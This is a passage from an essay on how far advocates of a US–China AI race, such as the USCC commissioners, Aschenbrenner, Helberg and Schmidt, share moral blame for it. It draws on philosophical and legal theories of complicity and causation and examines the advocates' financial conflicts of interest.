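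In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) discusses the legal advisers at the Justice Department who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memos interpreting the laws against torture so narrowly that harsh interrogations could go ahead. The lawyers mostly did not make the policy, but their opinions silenced objections from other departments and gave officials political cover. Kutz considers them morally tainted by the torture, even though much of it would probably have happened without them.

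The USCC commissioners could also give political cover, although their advice was not binding. They meet the first three conditions. They intended a race to AGI, since they asked Congress to "establish and fund" one. They could foresee the danger, given the public warnings of extinction the year before, and Congress had created the commission to advise it. The commissioners did not want a disaster, but neither does someone who lends a friend a car for an illegal drag race. In Bazargan-Forward's version of that case, the friend hits a pedestrian, and the lender bears some responsibility because she knew what the car was for. The commissioners could fairly reply that their programme would have been nothing like a drag race.

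It is less clear that the commissioners misled anyone. A member of Congress who voted for the programme because of Helberg's remark that China "is racing towards AGI" would not have made an informed choice, but the remark was not in the report. Nothing public suggests that Helberg doubted what he said, so the charge against him would be carelessness rather than deceit. Congress never created the programme, so the commissioners can't share the blame for its effects. Critics can still blame them for asking for it and for any risk that the request added.

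The second case is a think tank's research, such as the CSET studies that Biden's officials used to defend the chip controls. A think tank that writes for policymakers can foresee that they will use its studies, and officials who know little about chipmaking have to trust people who know more. But if the studies were accurate, they made the officials' choice better informed. Stringer also told the truth, but he did it to get someone killed. A researcher who gives accurate information to help a government make a difficult decision is to blame, if at all, only when the decision was wrong and she should have seen that it would be. People still disagree about whether the chip controls were wrong.

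Some researchers, including CSET's Tarun Chhabra, later worked on the controls as officials. Anyone who recommends a policy and then helps carry it out can't blame the choice on someone else. Chhabra deserves credit for his work on the controls if they were wise, and shares responsibility as an official if they were a mistake. His former colleagues don't share that responsibility just because they once worked with him.

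Aschenbrenner, the third case, wrote his essay as a private citizen. No law required Congress to consider it, though readers had some reason to trust a former OpenAI researcher about AI. He wanted a government AGI project, so he intended much of what his critics fear. His answer to Dwarkesh Patel showed that he also foresaw the risk of alerting China. But he told readers that he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, so an official who ignored that caveat and launched a crash programme would be making her own mistake.

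If Aschenbrenner's essay helped persuade officials to start such a programme and it ended badly, he would share some of the blame. He would probably deserve less than commissioners who had asked Congress for the same programme and got it, because they had a duty to advise Congress well and he had argued for using part of the US lead to work on safety.

### When officials use the argument for something else

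Wang told Trump in an advertisement that America "must win the AI war", but he also asked for federal standards for testing AI. If a senator quoted the advertisement as a reason to abolish those standards, Wang could say that he had wanted the opposite.

Bazargan-Forward imagines a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks some property. Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal wrongs the worker as well as the property's owners, because he uses the worker's mistake for a purpose the worker rejects and makes the worker liable for the damage. But the worker was just as careless as if he had forgotten the parking brake and a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a wall.

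Similarly, Wang could fairly complain about the senator, but that would not excuse any carelessness of his own. Whether Wang was careless depends on how likely the misuse was and how easily he could have prevented it. If the advertisement had also asked for testing standards, it would have been much harder to quote against them. An author who puts a safety condition next to the call to win has done most of what readers can expect, and if a politician then leaves out the condition, the politician is to blame.

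Even when their work is careless, authors aren't responsible for every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a legal test under which a careless person is liable only for the kind of harm that made the act careless. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts someone's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death falls outside that risk.

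Exaggerating China's progress is careless partly because it makes safety rules seem dispensable. If legislators repeal a rule because the exaggeration made it seem dispensable, the resulting harm is part of the risk that made the exaggeration careless. But if a thief learned from Aschenbrenner's essay that AI labs had poor security and robbed one, the robbery would have nothing to do with any exaggeration about China.

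### Blame inside a commission

An organisation's decisions usually pass through so many people that it is hard to say who is responsible for them. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls this the problem of many hands. People sometimes try to solve it by blaming only the organisation. Thompson objects that this treats all its members as equally to blame or equally excused, whatever each of them did.

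The commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks chose not to blame individuals. Its report said that "information was not shared" without naming who had failed to share it. One of its leaders later explained that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks this made the report a poor guide for future officials, who could not tell which jobs needed to change.

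He recommends describing failures more precisely. Investigators may be unable to find one person who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but they may be able to find out who skipped a safety precaution on the well. Likewise, no commissioner caused "the AI race", but 12 of them approved a recommendation for an AGI programme that had no safety terms, and any of them could have asked for some.

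Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can itself be an agent, with views that differ from those of its members. This can happen, for example, in an invented commission of three where each member supports a crash programme only if China is racing and the programme would be safe enough.

| | Is China racing? | Would a programme be safe enough? | Should America start one? |
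|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote on the first two questions and use the results to answer the third, their commission will recommend a programme that most of them oppose. Ben and Carla can each truthfully say they did not want it. List and Pettit would hold the commission responsible as well as its members, so that someone is still responsible for the decision.

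The USCC's members can't easily use Ben and Carla's excuse, because all 12 voted for the final text. They were voting on a report with 32 recommendations, though, so some may have disliked the first one and accepted it for the sake of the rest. That might be a reasonable compromise over a minor recommendation, but a member with serious doubts about racing to AGI should have made them public.

Within the USCC, Michael Kuiken proposed and argued for the AGI programme, so he deserves more of the blame or credit than a colleague who only voted for it. Helberg alone is responsible for what he told Reuters. Staff who draft a report are responsible for errors they carelessly introduce and for doubts they hide, but commissioners have a duty to read what they approve. It would be unfair to blame Luong for the AGI recommendation just because she works for the commission.

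### The Effective Altruism Forum dispute

In November 2024, some people who had no part in the commission's report also argued about whether they were to blame for it. They did so on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to help others and includes many people who work on AI safety. One commenter had spent the day crying and wrote that "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay. Another asked in reply whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write the chapter on China the way he did. The argument for shared blame was that he had found a mentor and many of his ideas in the movement, and might never have written the essay without them. Nobody in the exchange knew whether the essay had influenced the commissioners.

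Teaching someone doesn't make the teacher complicit in whatever the student later writes. Under Lepora and Goodin's conditions, a mentor would be complicit only if they knew, or were to blame for not knowing, that their help was contributing to something wrong. One commenter doubted that Aschenbrenner's mentors had hoped to make an arms race more likely. A mentor who had read a draft and urged him to drop his doubts about China would bear much more responsibility.

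Another commenter blamed the AI safety movement as a whole, arguing that it had spent years telling people superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so it was predictable that some would try to build it first. A critic of this view asked whether people who believed the warning should have lied. The risk was foreseeable, but keeping quiet would have left the public unaware of the danger. The critic added that much of the movement had opposed talking openly about AI's power, so it made no sense to blame everyone equally.

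The movement, unlike the USCC, also had no vote or other procedure by which it could have approved the essay, so it is a poor candidate for blame as a group in List and Pettit's sense. Its members even disagreed about export controls, which some supported and others thought would fuel an arms race. Those who lobbied for the controls are responsible for that choice, not those who opposed them.

The commenter who cried may have been reacting reasonably. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this agent-regret. Someone who had helped Aschenbrenner early in his career could feel it about the commission's report without having done anything wrong.

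## How much blame is left if the race would have happened anyway?

If Aschenbrenner had never written *Situational Awareness*, the United States and China would still have been rivals. AI companies would still have expected enormous profits from AGI, and better chips and algorithms would still have made powerful AI cheaper to build. China had announced its ambition to lead in AI seven years before the essay, and the NSCAI had urged America to win three years before it. So an advocate could admit that racing is dangerous and that the essay encouraged it, but argue that the race would have happened anyway.

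The excuse that the race would have happened anyway depends on overdetermination, which means that an outcome had enough causes that removing one would not have prevented it. Competition between AI companies is probably overdetermined, but it is much less clear that a race between governments to build AGI is, since China has shown no public sign of running one. Even where the excuse is true, it removes less of the advocates' blame than it seems to.

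### Why the simplest test clears everyone

Under the "but for" test, an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, call this test dominant in philosophy, law and economics, but consider it inadequate. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, give an example that shows why. Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Two people could lift it, but all three do. Without any one of them, the other two would still have freed the jogger, so by this test nobody helped. Similarly, if several essays together started a race that would still have started had any single essay been missing, each author could say the other essays were enough, and by this test none of them would have contributed.

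The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a better test, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of things that actually happened and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that act. Any two of the three walkers could lift the trunk, but one alone could not, so each of the three is a cause. A child picking up twigs nearby is not, because any set that was enough to lift the trunk would still be enough without the child. Likewise, a blog post that nobody read would not be a cause of the race.

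Blame also depends on when an advocate spoke. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, even though his rock would have broken it if hers hadn't. An advocate who speaks after officials have made a decision is in Billy's position. Wang's "AI war" advertisement can't have contributed to Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order on AI safety, because Trump had revoked it the day before.

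In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees argue that someone who helped cause a harm is to blame for it only if they chose freely and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They imagine two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. The first could not have saved the victim, because the second would have fired anyway. Braham and van Hees still hold the first sniper responsible, because he could have avoided being one of the killers.

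The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar verdict in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. He limited the blame to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For example, a man shot by two gunmen would have lived if the gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire isn't to blame, because the two gunmen could have prevented the death without him.

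Another of Parfit's cases gives advocates a better defence. X has tricked a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, since the man is about to die anyway. An advocate who knew that a dangerous race was coming, and wrote to make it safer, would be in a similar position. Aschenbrenner's advice to protect the labs and spend part of an American lead on safety fits this defence fairly well. But the less certain the race was, the less this defence can excuse. Y knows that the man is dying, whereas nobody in 2024 knew that two governments would race to AGI.

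### Measuring shared responsibility

The NESS test gives only a yes or a no. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a scale from 0 to 1. An act that helped cause an outcome has a degree of responsibility of

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so each scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0.

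Now suppose five influential texts call for a race, and any three would have been enough to start it. If two had never appeared, each of the other three would have been necessary. So *k* is 2, and each of the five texts scores 1/3.

If only three texts had appeared, each would have scored 1 on this scale. Oddly, an author could then have cut her score to 1/3 by persuading two colleagues to publish as well. Braham and van Hees object that the scale measures how many other causes there were, rather than how much each act contributed to the outcome. For each act, they prefer to count the sets of acts that are enough to produce the outcome but would not be enough without that act. They then divide by the total count for all the acts, so that everyone's shares add up to 1. Five equally influential texts would get 1/5 each.

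The two measures can give very different results for an unusually persuasive voice. Suppose one famous essay could start a race alone, any three of four ordinary essays together could also start one, and all five are published. Braham and van Hees work through a committee vote with the same structure.

| | Chockler and Halpern | Braham and van Hees |
|---|---|---|
| The famous essay | 1/3 | 11/23, or 48% |
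| Each ordinary essay | 1/3 | 3/23, or 13% |

On Chockler and Halpern's scale, the famous essay becomes decisive if two ordinary ones disappear. An ordinary essay becomes decisive if the famous one and one other ordinary one disappear. Both cases take two changes, so every essay gets the same score. Braham and van Hees count 11 sets of essays that need the famous one, which can be alone or with one or two others, but only three that need any particular ordinary essay. Their measure better shows that the famous author contributed more.

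Nobody can count the combinations of texts that would have started an AI race, so neither measure can give Aschenbrenner's actual share. Braham and van Hees also accept that someone who contributed only in part might still be fully responsible.

### What the author believed

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should expect to have, given what they believe before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

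Suppose that an author is about to publish a call for a race. She thinks there is a 50% chance that governments have already decided to race, so that her essay will contribute nothing. She sees a 30% chance that it will be one of five texts of which three are enough, and a 20% chance that it will be decisive. Her degree of blame for the race is then

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3.

It stays at 0.3 even if she later learns that the governments had already decided. So to escape this kind of blame, an advocate has to show that when she wrote, she had good reason to think the race was inevitable, not just that it turned out to be.

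She also can't escape blame by carelessly convincing herself that the race would have happened anyway, because Chockler and Halpern's measure can use the beliefs she should have had rather than the ones she had. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure gets a blame score of zero based on his own beliefs, but a high score based on the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and checked the patient.

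Their measures deliberately leave out what people intended and what else they could have done. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering his alternatives. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) notes that the measures also ignore how good or bad the outcomes are. The author's score of 0.3 would be the same whether the race killed millions of people or only wasted money.

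### A small chance of a large harm

An alternative is to multiply the size of a possible harm by the chance that an act causes it. Parfit used elections to show why even tiny chances can matter. Suppose that a vote has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and that the country has 200 million people. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is then twice what the average American would gain from that candidate's victory. The vote is worthwhile if this benefit outweighs the burden of voting. Parfit also pointed out that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore a one in a million chance of killing a million people.

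The same calculation works for an essay. Suppose a race to AGI would add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people. The race would then cause one million expected deaths, and an essay with a one in 10,000 chance of tipping governments into the race would cause 100 expected deaths.

Now suppose that the race is certain to happen, but the essay has a one in 100 chance of making it start a year sooner. Losing a year of safety research would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the same disaster, or 100,000 expected deaths. Multiplying that by the one in 100 chance gives 1,000 expected deaths from the essay. In this example, an author who could only hasten an inevitable race causes ten times as many expected deaths as one who might have started it.

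"The race would have happened anyway" is a defense only against the charge that an author started it. The author might still have some responsibility for how fierce the race is, for its starting early, or for making talks with Beijing harder. Braham and van Hees similarly point out that someone who vetoes every female candidate can be responsible for a man's election without being responsible for which man wins.

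The sum also has to include the good an essay might do. If the essay in the second example were equally likely to get labs to protect their models, and that protection reduced the danger by the same 0.1 points, the two effects would cancel out. Aschenbrenner believed that his advice would make the world safer on balance. Critics who use this approach need to show that he should have expected the opposite, which again requires arguing over whether racing was justified.

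### Can one essay tip the balance?

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) defended the expected-effect approach with the example of buying a chicken. If every hundredth purchase makes the butcher order another 100 chickens, each customer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 100 chickens to suffer. The expected effect of each purchase is one chicken suffering, the same as the average effect of all the purchases. Some philosophers think this approach often overstates what one person can do.

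Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, replies with the case of Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A purchase could trigger another 5,000 shirts, but a customer who knows Richard's sales figures knows that hers almost certainly won't. The expected effect of her purchase is close to zero, far below the average of one shirt per purchase.

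Governments may also be far from the point at which they would act. Congress did not fund a crash programme for AGI even after the USCC asked for one, so a single essay probably had very little chance of producing one in 2024. But an essay, unlike a T-shirt purchase, can change many minds at once, and a widely read one might move a government to act when a hundred obscure ones could not. Some decisions, such as a narrow vote on a safety rule, are also much easier to sway than a decision to fund a crash programme.

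The philosopher Julia Nefsky is also sceptical. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she objects that these cases involve either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. She argues that people's main reasons to contribute to a joint effort depend on whether their contribution could play a non-superfluous causal role. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) quotes an example in which three people find two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill, and the third has only a quarter. Together the bills buy three bars, and the quarter adds nothing. The people with the bills therefore have a strong reason to put them in, but the person with the quarter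 has little reason to contribute.

An essay that only repeats what every official already believes is superfluous, like the quarter. Nefsky's test would excuse its author from blame for the race, but it wouldn't excuse someone whose essay might have helped start the race and happened not to. Nye and colleagues accept her point about superfluous contributions, but argue that the strength of our reasons to act should also be proportional to the expected benefits. Otherwise it is hard to explain why someone should campaign in a tight election rather than argue with hostile strangers on social media. Their addition helps in judging advocates, because an obscure blog post and *Situational Awareness* might both have helped to start a race, but *Situational Awareness* was far more likely to.

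### How much difference did *Situational Awareness* make?

Aschenbrenner's essay reached powerful people. Goldman (2025), in a Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner, reported that policymakers and national security officials passed it around, and that Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman he had sensed that "some general or national security person" would read it and decide it required action. But Goldman doesn't identify an official who changed a decision because of it.

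"Situational Awareness" was less original than its success suggests. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it very well. A former OpenAI researcher thought the timing was perfect, even if some details were wrong. Hanania gave Aschenbrenner more credit, calling his thinking about geopolitics one of his distinctive contributions. Hanania believed that the West did not yet see AI primarily as a matter of national security, but he overlooked the NSCAI's report and the chip controls of 2022. Aschenbrenner seems to have connected two existing beliefs. Many people in the labs expected AGI soon, and many people in Washington feared Chinese technology, but few had read a detailed argument that joined the two.

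Somebody else would probably have made the connection before long. Amodei published his call for a coalition of democracies four months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and the USCC published its call for a Manhattan Project a month after that. DeepSeek's R1 would have alarmed Washington in January 2025 even if none of them had written anything. So Aschenbrenner can most plausibly be blamed for making a race for AGI respectable some months early, or for making the argument for it more vivid. Those months could matter if AGI arrives as soon as he expected, but nobody has shown how many months early he was.

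Aaronson also worried that people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay, even if Aschenbrenner didn't share their view. He named David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among the influential advocates of acceleration. The worry is reasonable, but it also suggests the essay's influence was limited, because people who already wanted to go faster needed it less.

### Early and late voices

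Being early can make an author more responsible if later authors follow. In the example of five texts, any three of which would start a race, the first author's degree of responsibility rises from 1/3 to 1 if the first text inspired two of the others, because without it only two texts would have appeared and there would have been no race. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that the same act can be a cause in one model but not in a slightly different one. He considers this an advantage because it makes people argue about which model fits the facts.

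The facts do not support giving Aschenbrenner the higher score. The NSCAI reported before he wrote his essay, and no public evidence shows that he inspired Amodei or the commissioners. If a commissioner revealed that the proposal for an AGI programme came from the essay, Aschenbrenner would bear considerably more responsibility for that proposal.

People who start calling for a race late usually add less, because their readers have heard the argument before. But they also have less excuse for ignoring the objections, so someone who calls for a race in 2026 may deserve more blame than Aschenbrenner even if they have less effect.

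Aschenbrenner expected progress in AI to make both governments take it seriously even without his essay. If he had good reason to believe this, he is less to blame for the existence of a race. But he wanted Washington to act sooner than it otherwise would, so he can't say that he expected his essay to change nothing. Admirers who credit him with making Washington take AI seriously also can't defend him by saying that it already did.

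### Carelessness without consequences

Suppose a new bridge will open if either of two inspectors approves it. Both approve it without looking, and it collapses. Neither could have kept it closed alone, but both helped to cause the collapse, and neither can excuse his carelessness by pointing to the other's. A third inspector also approves the bridge without looking, but his form gets lost in the post. He did not contribute to the collapse, but he was just as careless as the other two, and his employer would have the same reason not to trust him with another bridge.

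Jacob Helberg's statement that "China is racing towards AGI" may have changed nobody's mind. If so, he is not to blame for any race that follows. But saying "is" instead of "might be" was careless, and it would have been just as careless if a hundred other people had said the same thing that day.

The excuse that the race would have happened anyway is stronger for an author who was careful. If she checked the evidence about China, weighed the dangers of racing, and had good reason to think her essay would neither hasten the race nor make it worse, she deserves little blame.

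## Do financial interests make advocates more blameworthy?

Some of the people who urged America to win an AI race stood to make money if it tried. A financial interest can affect how much someone is to blame in several ways, or not at all, though critics often mention it as though it settled the question. Suppose a surveyor who owns shares in the local roofing firm tells a family that their roof needs replacing.

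- The shares are evidence that he may be biased, so the family should get a second opinion.
- If he kept quiet about the shares, he breached a duty to disclose them, even if the roof really is rotten.
- If he recommended a new roof because he wanted the shares to go up, his motive makes the advice worse.
- If he bought the shares because he had inspected many local roofs and sincerely thought they were failing, he did nothing wrong, as long as he told the family.

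Public records are good evidence of what an advocate owned and whom he told. They are much weaker evidence of why he spoke.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness* and launched a hedge fund of the same name, according to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025). *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*, an analysis of the fund's filings, dates the launch to September 2024 and puts the fund's starting capital at about $225 million. The backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

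Aschenbrenner's hedge fund invested in line with his essay's forecast. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, found that the fund reported about $5.5 billion in American holdings in February 2026, with large stakes in electricity generation and computing. A national effort to build AGI would need a lot of both, so Aschenbrenner stood to profit if the US government took his advice.

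The fund then made large bets against chip makers. On 31 March 2026 it held put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on $8.46 billion of shares, mostly in companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom. Barchart reported that this included more than $1.5 billion of Nvidia shares. The fund would have paid much less than these amounts for the options themselves. The options may have been insurance for its other AI investments. Still, they show that Aschenbrenner's financial interest was more complicated than wanting every AI company's shares to rise.

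In July 2026 the fund nearly collapsed. It had borrowed heavily, and when AI shares fell sharply, its banks demanded more collateral. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Aschenbrenner sold most of his listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below the market price. About $10 billion was left. Roytburg put the fund's peak at $45 billion, but Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, put its value before the crisis at more than $20 billion. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's November report, *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

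A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had put almost all his own wealth into the fund. Sholto Douglas, a friend of his who works at Anthropic, described this as putting his money where his mouth is. The investment is good evidence that Aschenbrenner believed AI would advance quickly, but much weaker evidence that he believed what he wrote about China, because a power company's shares can rise with demand for data centres whether or not China is racing.

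The charge that he hid his interest is weak. He talked about investing in a long podcast tied to the launch, and said that someone who invested before markets understood AGI could "maybe make 100x". Readers who knew about the fund could take his interest into account. That interest has grown since then. The fund's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $5 billion in November 2026, so anything he now writes about AI policy deserves more suspicion of self-interest than the 2024 essay did.

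Some of Aschenbrenner's critics object to the investing itself. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Goldman that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital" to AI. Buying shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, though it can push up the share price and make it easier for the company to raise money. This would be a reason to blame Aschenbrenner as an investor, but it would apply equally to someone who bought the same shares and had never written about China.

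### Belief first or stake first?

If someone held a view before they could profit from it, the profit can't have created the view. The table shows whether the view or the financial interest came first for four advocates.

| Advocate | View on record | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Talk at OpenAI before April 2024, essay in June 2024 | Hedge fund from 2024 |
| Helberg | Book on technological conflict with China, October 2021 | Adviser to Palantir's chief executive from 2023 |
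| Schmidt | Warnings as NSCAI chair from 2019 | Technology investments before and during his time as chair |
| Wang | "AI war" advertisement, January 2025 | Scale AI's $249 million Pentagon deal, 2022 |

A former OpenAI employee told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed some of the essay's themes in a company-wide talk. That suggests he held these views before he had a fund to promote. Some former colleagues suspected that he had planned the fund while still at OpenAI, because he launched it so soon after leaving. Nobody has confirmed this, and even if he had, that wouldn't show that he invented the views to sell the fund.

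The order of events is clearer for Helberg. His book, *The Wires of War*, called for Washington and Silicon Valley to work closely together against China two years before he joined Palantir, a defence contractor that sells AI software. His salary there can't explain why he first worried about China, but it might make it harder for him to stop. Money can affect a debate even without changing anyone's mind, because companies hire people who already agree with them, and those people then have more time, a larger audience and a reason not to reconsider.

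Having a financial stake before making the argument doesn't prove insincerity either. Wang may have sold AI to the military because he already thought America needed it. Arguing against one's own financial interest is better evidence of sincerity. In March 2025 Schmidt and Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, although it would probably have brought AI companies a lot of government money.

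Schmidt's investments in China also complicate the claim that he raised the alarm for profit. In 2019, while he chaired the NSCAI, a foundation that he controlled with his wife put nearly $17 million into a fund linked to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investor in AI companies. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* treats this as inconsistent with his warnings. It might be, but a tougher American policy could also have cost the foundation money. The sum was small for a billionaire, so it proves little about his motives either way.

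### Investors on official commissions

Schmidt's American interests were much larger. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) lists an early investment in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military, a stake in the start-up Abacus.AI and a 20% share of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. According to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, funds that Schmidt ran or had a stake in made at least 57 investments in AI. The NSCAI recommended much more federal spending on AI, which could benefit companies like these. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* makes a similar point about his support for subsidies to chipmakers.

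American law regulates such conflicts rather than banning people who have them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires official advisory bodies to hold open meetings and keep public records, with some exceptions. Senator Warren's office (2022) noted in a letter to the defence secretary that the Act covered the NSCAI, and that the officials responsible for such a body must check its members' interests against ethics law. Members of executive-branch committees usually count as special government employees. Ethics laws forbid them to take part "personally and substantially" in matters that affect their own finances (Senator Warren's office, 2022).

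That prohibition covers only "particular matters", which focus on specific parties or on an identifiable group such as one industry. Advising the Pentagon to buy from Rebellion Defense would clearly count, but advising Congress to double research spending across many fields probably would not. Officials can also waive the rule if they decide the need for a member's expertise outweighs the conflict of interest. Some flexibility makes sense, since many people who understand AI work for companies that sell it. Warren asked whether Schmidt had followed the rules, which doesn't establish that he broke them.

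The public had little chance to judge Schmidt's interests. He gave the government a 38-page disclosure, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, but the government withheld all of it when Winters's organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked for records. The organisation also had to sue to get a court order requiring the NSCAI to open its meetings and files. A confidential disclosure lets ethics officials look for conflicts, but readers of the NSCAI's report could not use it to decide how far to trust the advice. Schmidt met his duty to tell the government, so the rules and the NSCAI deserve most of the criticism for the secrecy.

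The Tech Transparency Project also found that in September 2019 an employee of Schmidt's private venture, Schmidt Futures, asked NSCAI staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A research director agreed to help. Special government employees like Schmidt may not use official staff for private business, so if the meetings really were private, this may have broken the rules. That would be a misuse of his office, but it wouldn't be evidence that his warnings were false.

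The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers the USCC's activities, but the ban on taking part in matters that affect one's own finances applies to the executive branch and independent agencies, and the USCC works for Congress. In *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024), experts told The Intercept that they saw no legal conflict that would keep Helberg off the commission. One of them, William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, still called it a clear conflict of interest for a Palantir adviser to make recommendations about China.

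Helberg's largest interests may have been outside Palantir. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that his 2025 financial disclosure listed Palantir shares worth between $100,001 and $250,000, among total assets of at least $112 million. Those assets included interests in funds that had backed OpenAI. In its AGI recommendation, the USCC asked Congress to fund "leading AI" companies, presumably including OpenAI. But the disclosure came after Helberg had left the commission, so it doesn't show what he owned when he voted.

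When Helberg later joined the State Department, he promised to sell his Palantir shares but planned to keep hundreds of other investments. Shaw (2025) reports in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy* that senators barely discussed these conflicts of interest at his confirmation hearing.

### Is disclosure enough?

Helberg did not hide his job at Palantir. His biography on the commission's website opened with it, and *There's a 'tech war' brewing between the U.S. and China* (Daniel, 2023) identified him as a Palantir adviser when quoting him on that "tech war". But nobody mentioned Palantir at a commission hearing in February 2024 where he spoke about the Chinese threat. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The Intercept that Helberg should make clear whether he was speaking for Congress or as a company adviser, but that doing so would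 not remove his financial interest.

Disclosing a financial interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Congress and a commission have more time to check advice than the guessers did, but the experiment is still a good reason not to treat disclosure as permission to exaggerate.

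A commissioner with a large stake in AI companies could instead abstain from a vote on funding them. The commission would lose one vote but could still hear their evidence. For broader advice, such as how worried to be about China, abstaining would exclude too many people who know the subject, so disclosure and independent evidence are probably better.

### Money on several sides

Palantir's managers have told investors that fear of China is good for business. Chief executive Alex Karp said on an earnings call that as the Chinese threat became more real, "the more battle-tested and real your software has to be". Transformer reports that Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The company therefore stood to gain from the argument, but Karp may still have believed it, and investors would expect him to tell them about a likely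 source of sales.

Companies also use the argument to avoid costs. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules that could force it to pay for training data. Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for the website against SB 1047, invests in AI companies that the bill could have affected. The AI Now Institute traces the pattern back to industry campaigns against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. Readers of OpenAI's submission at least knew who had written it, so they could easily work out what the company had to gain.

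Advocacy groups can make a financial interest harder to see. In 2025, the American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements warning about an AI race with China. Meta funds the group, but viewers can't tell that from its name. Such a group should tell viewers plainly who funds it.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry's agenda. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". That promise could cover many safety rules, so voters should ask which policies the fund means and how each would help China.

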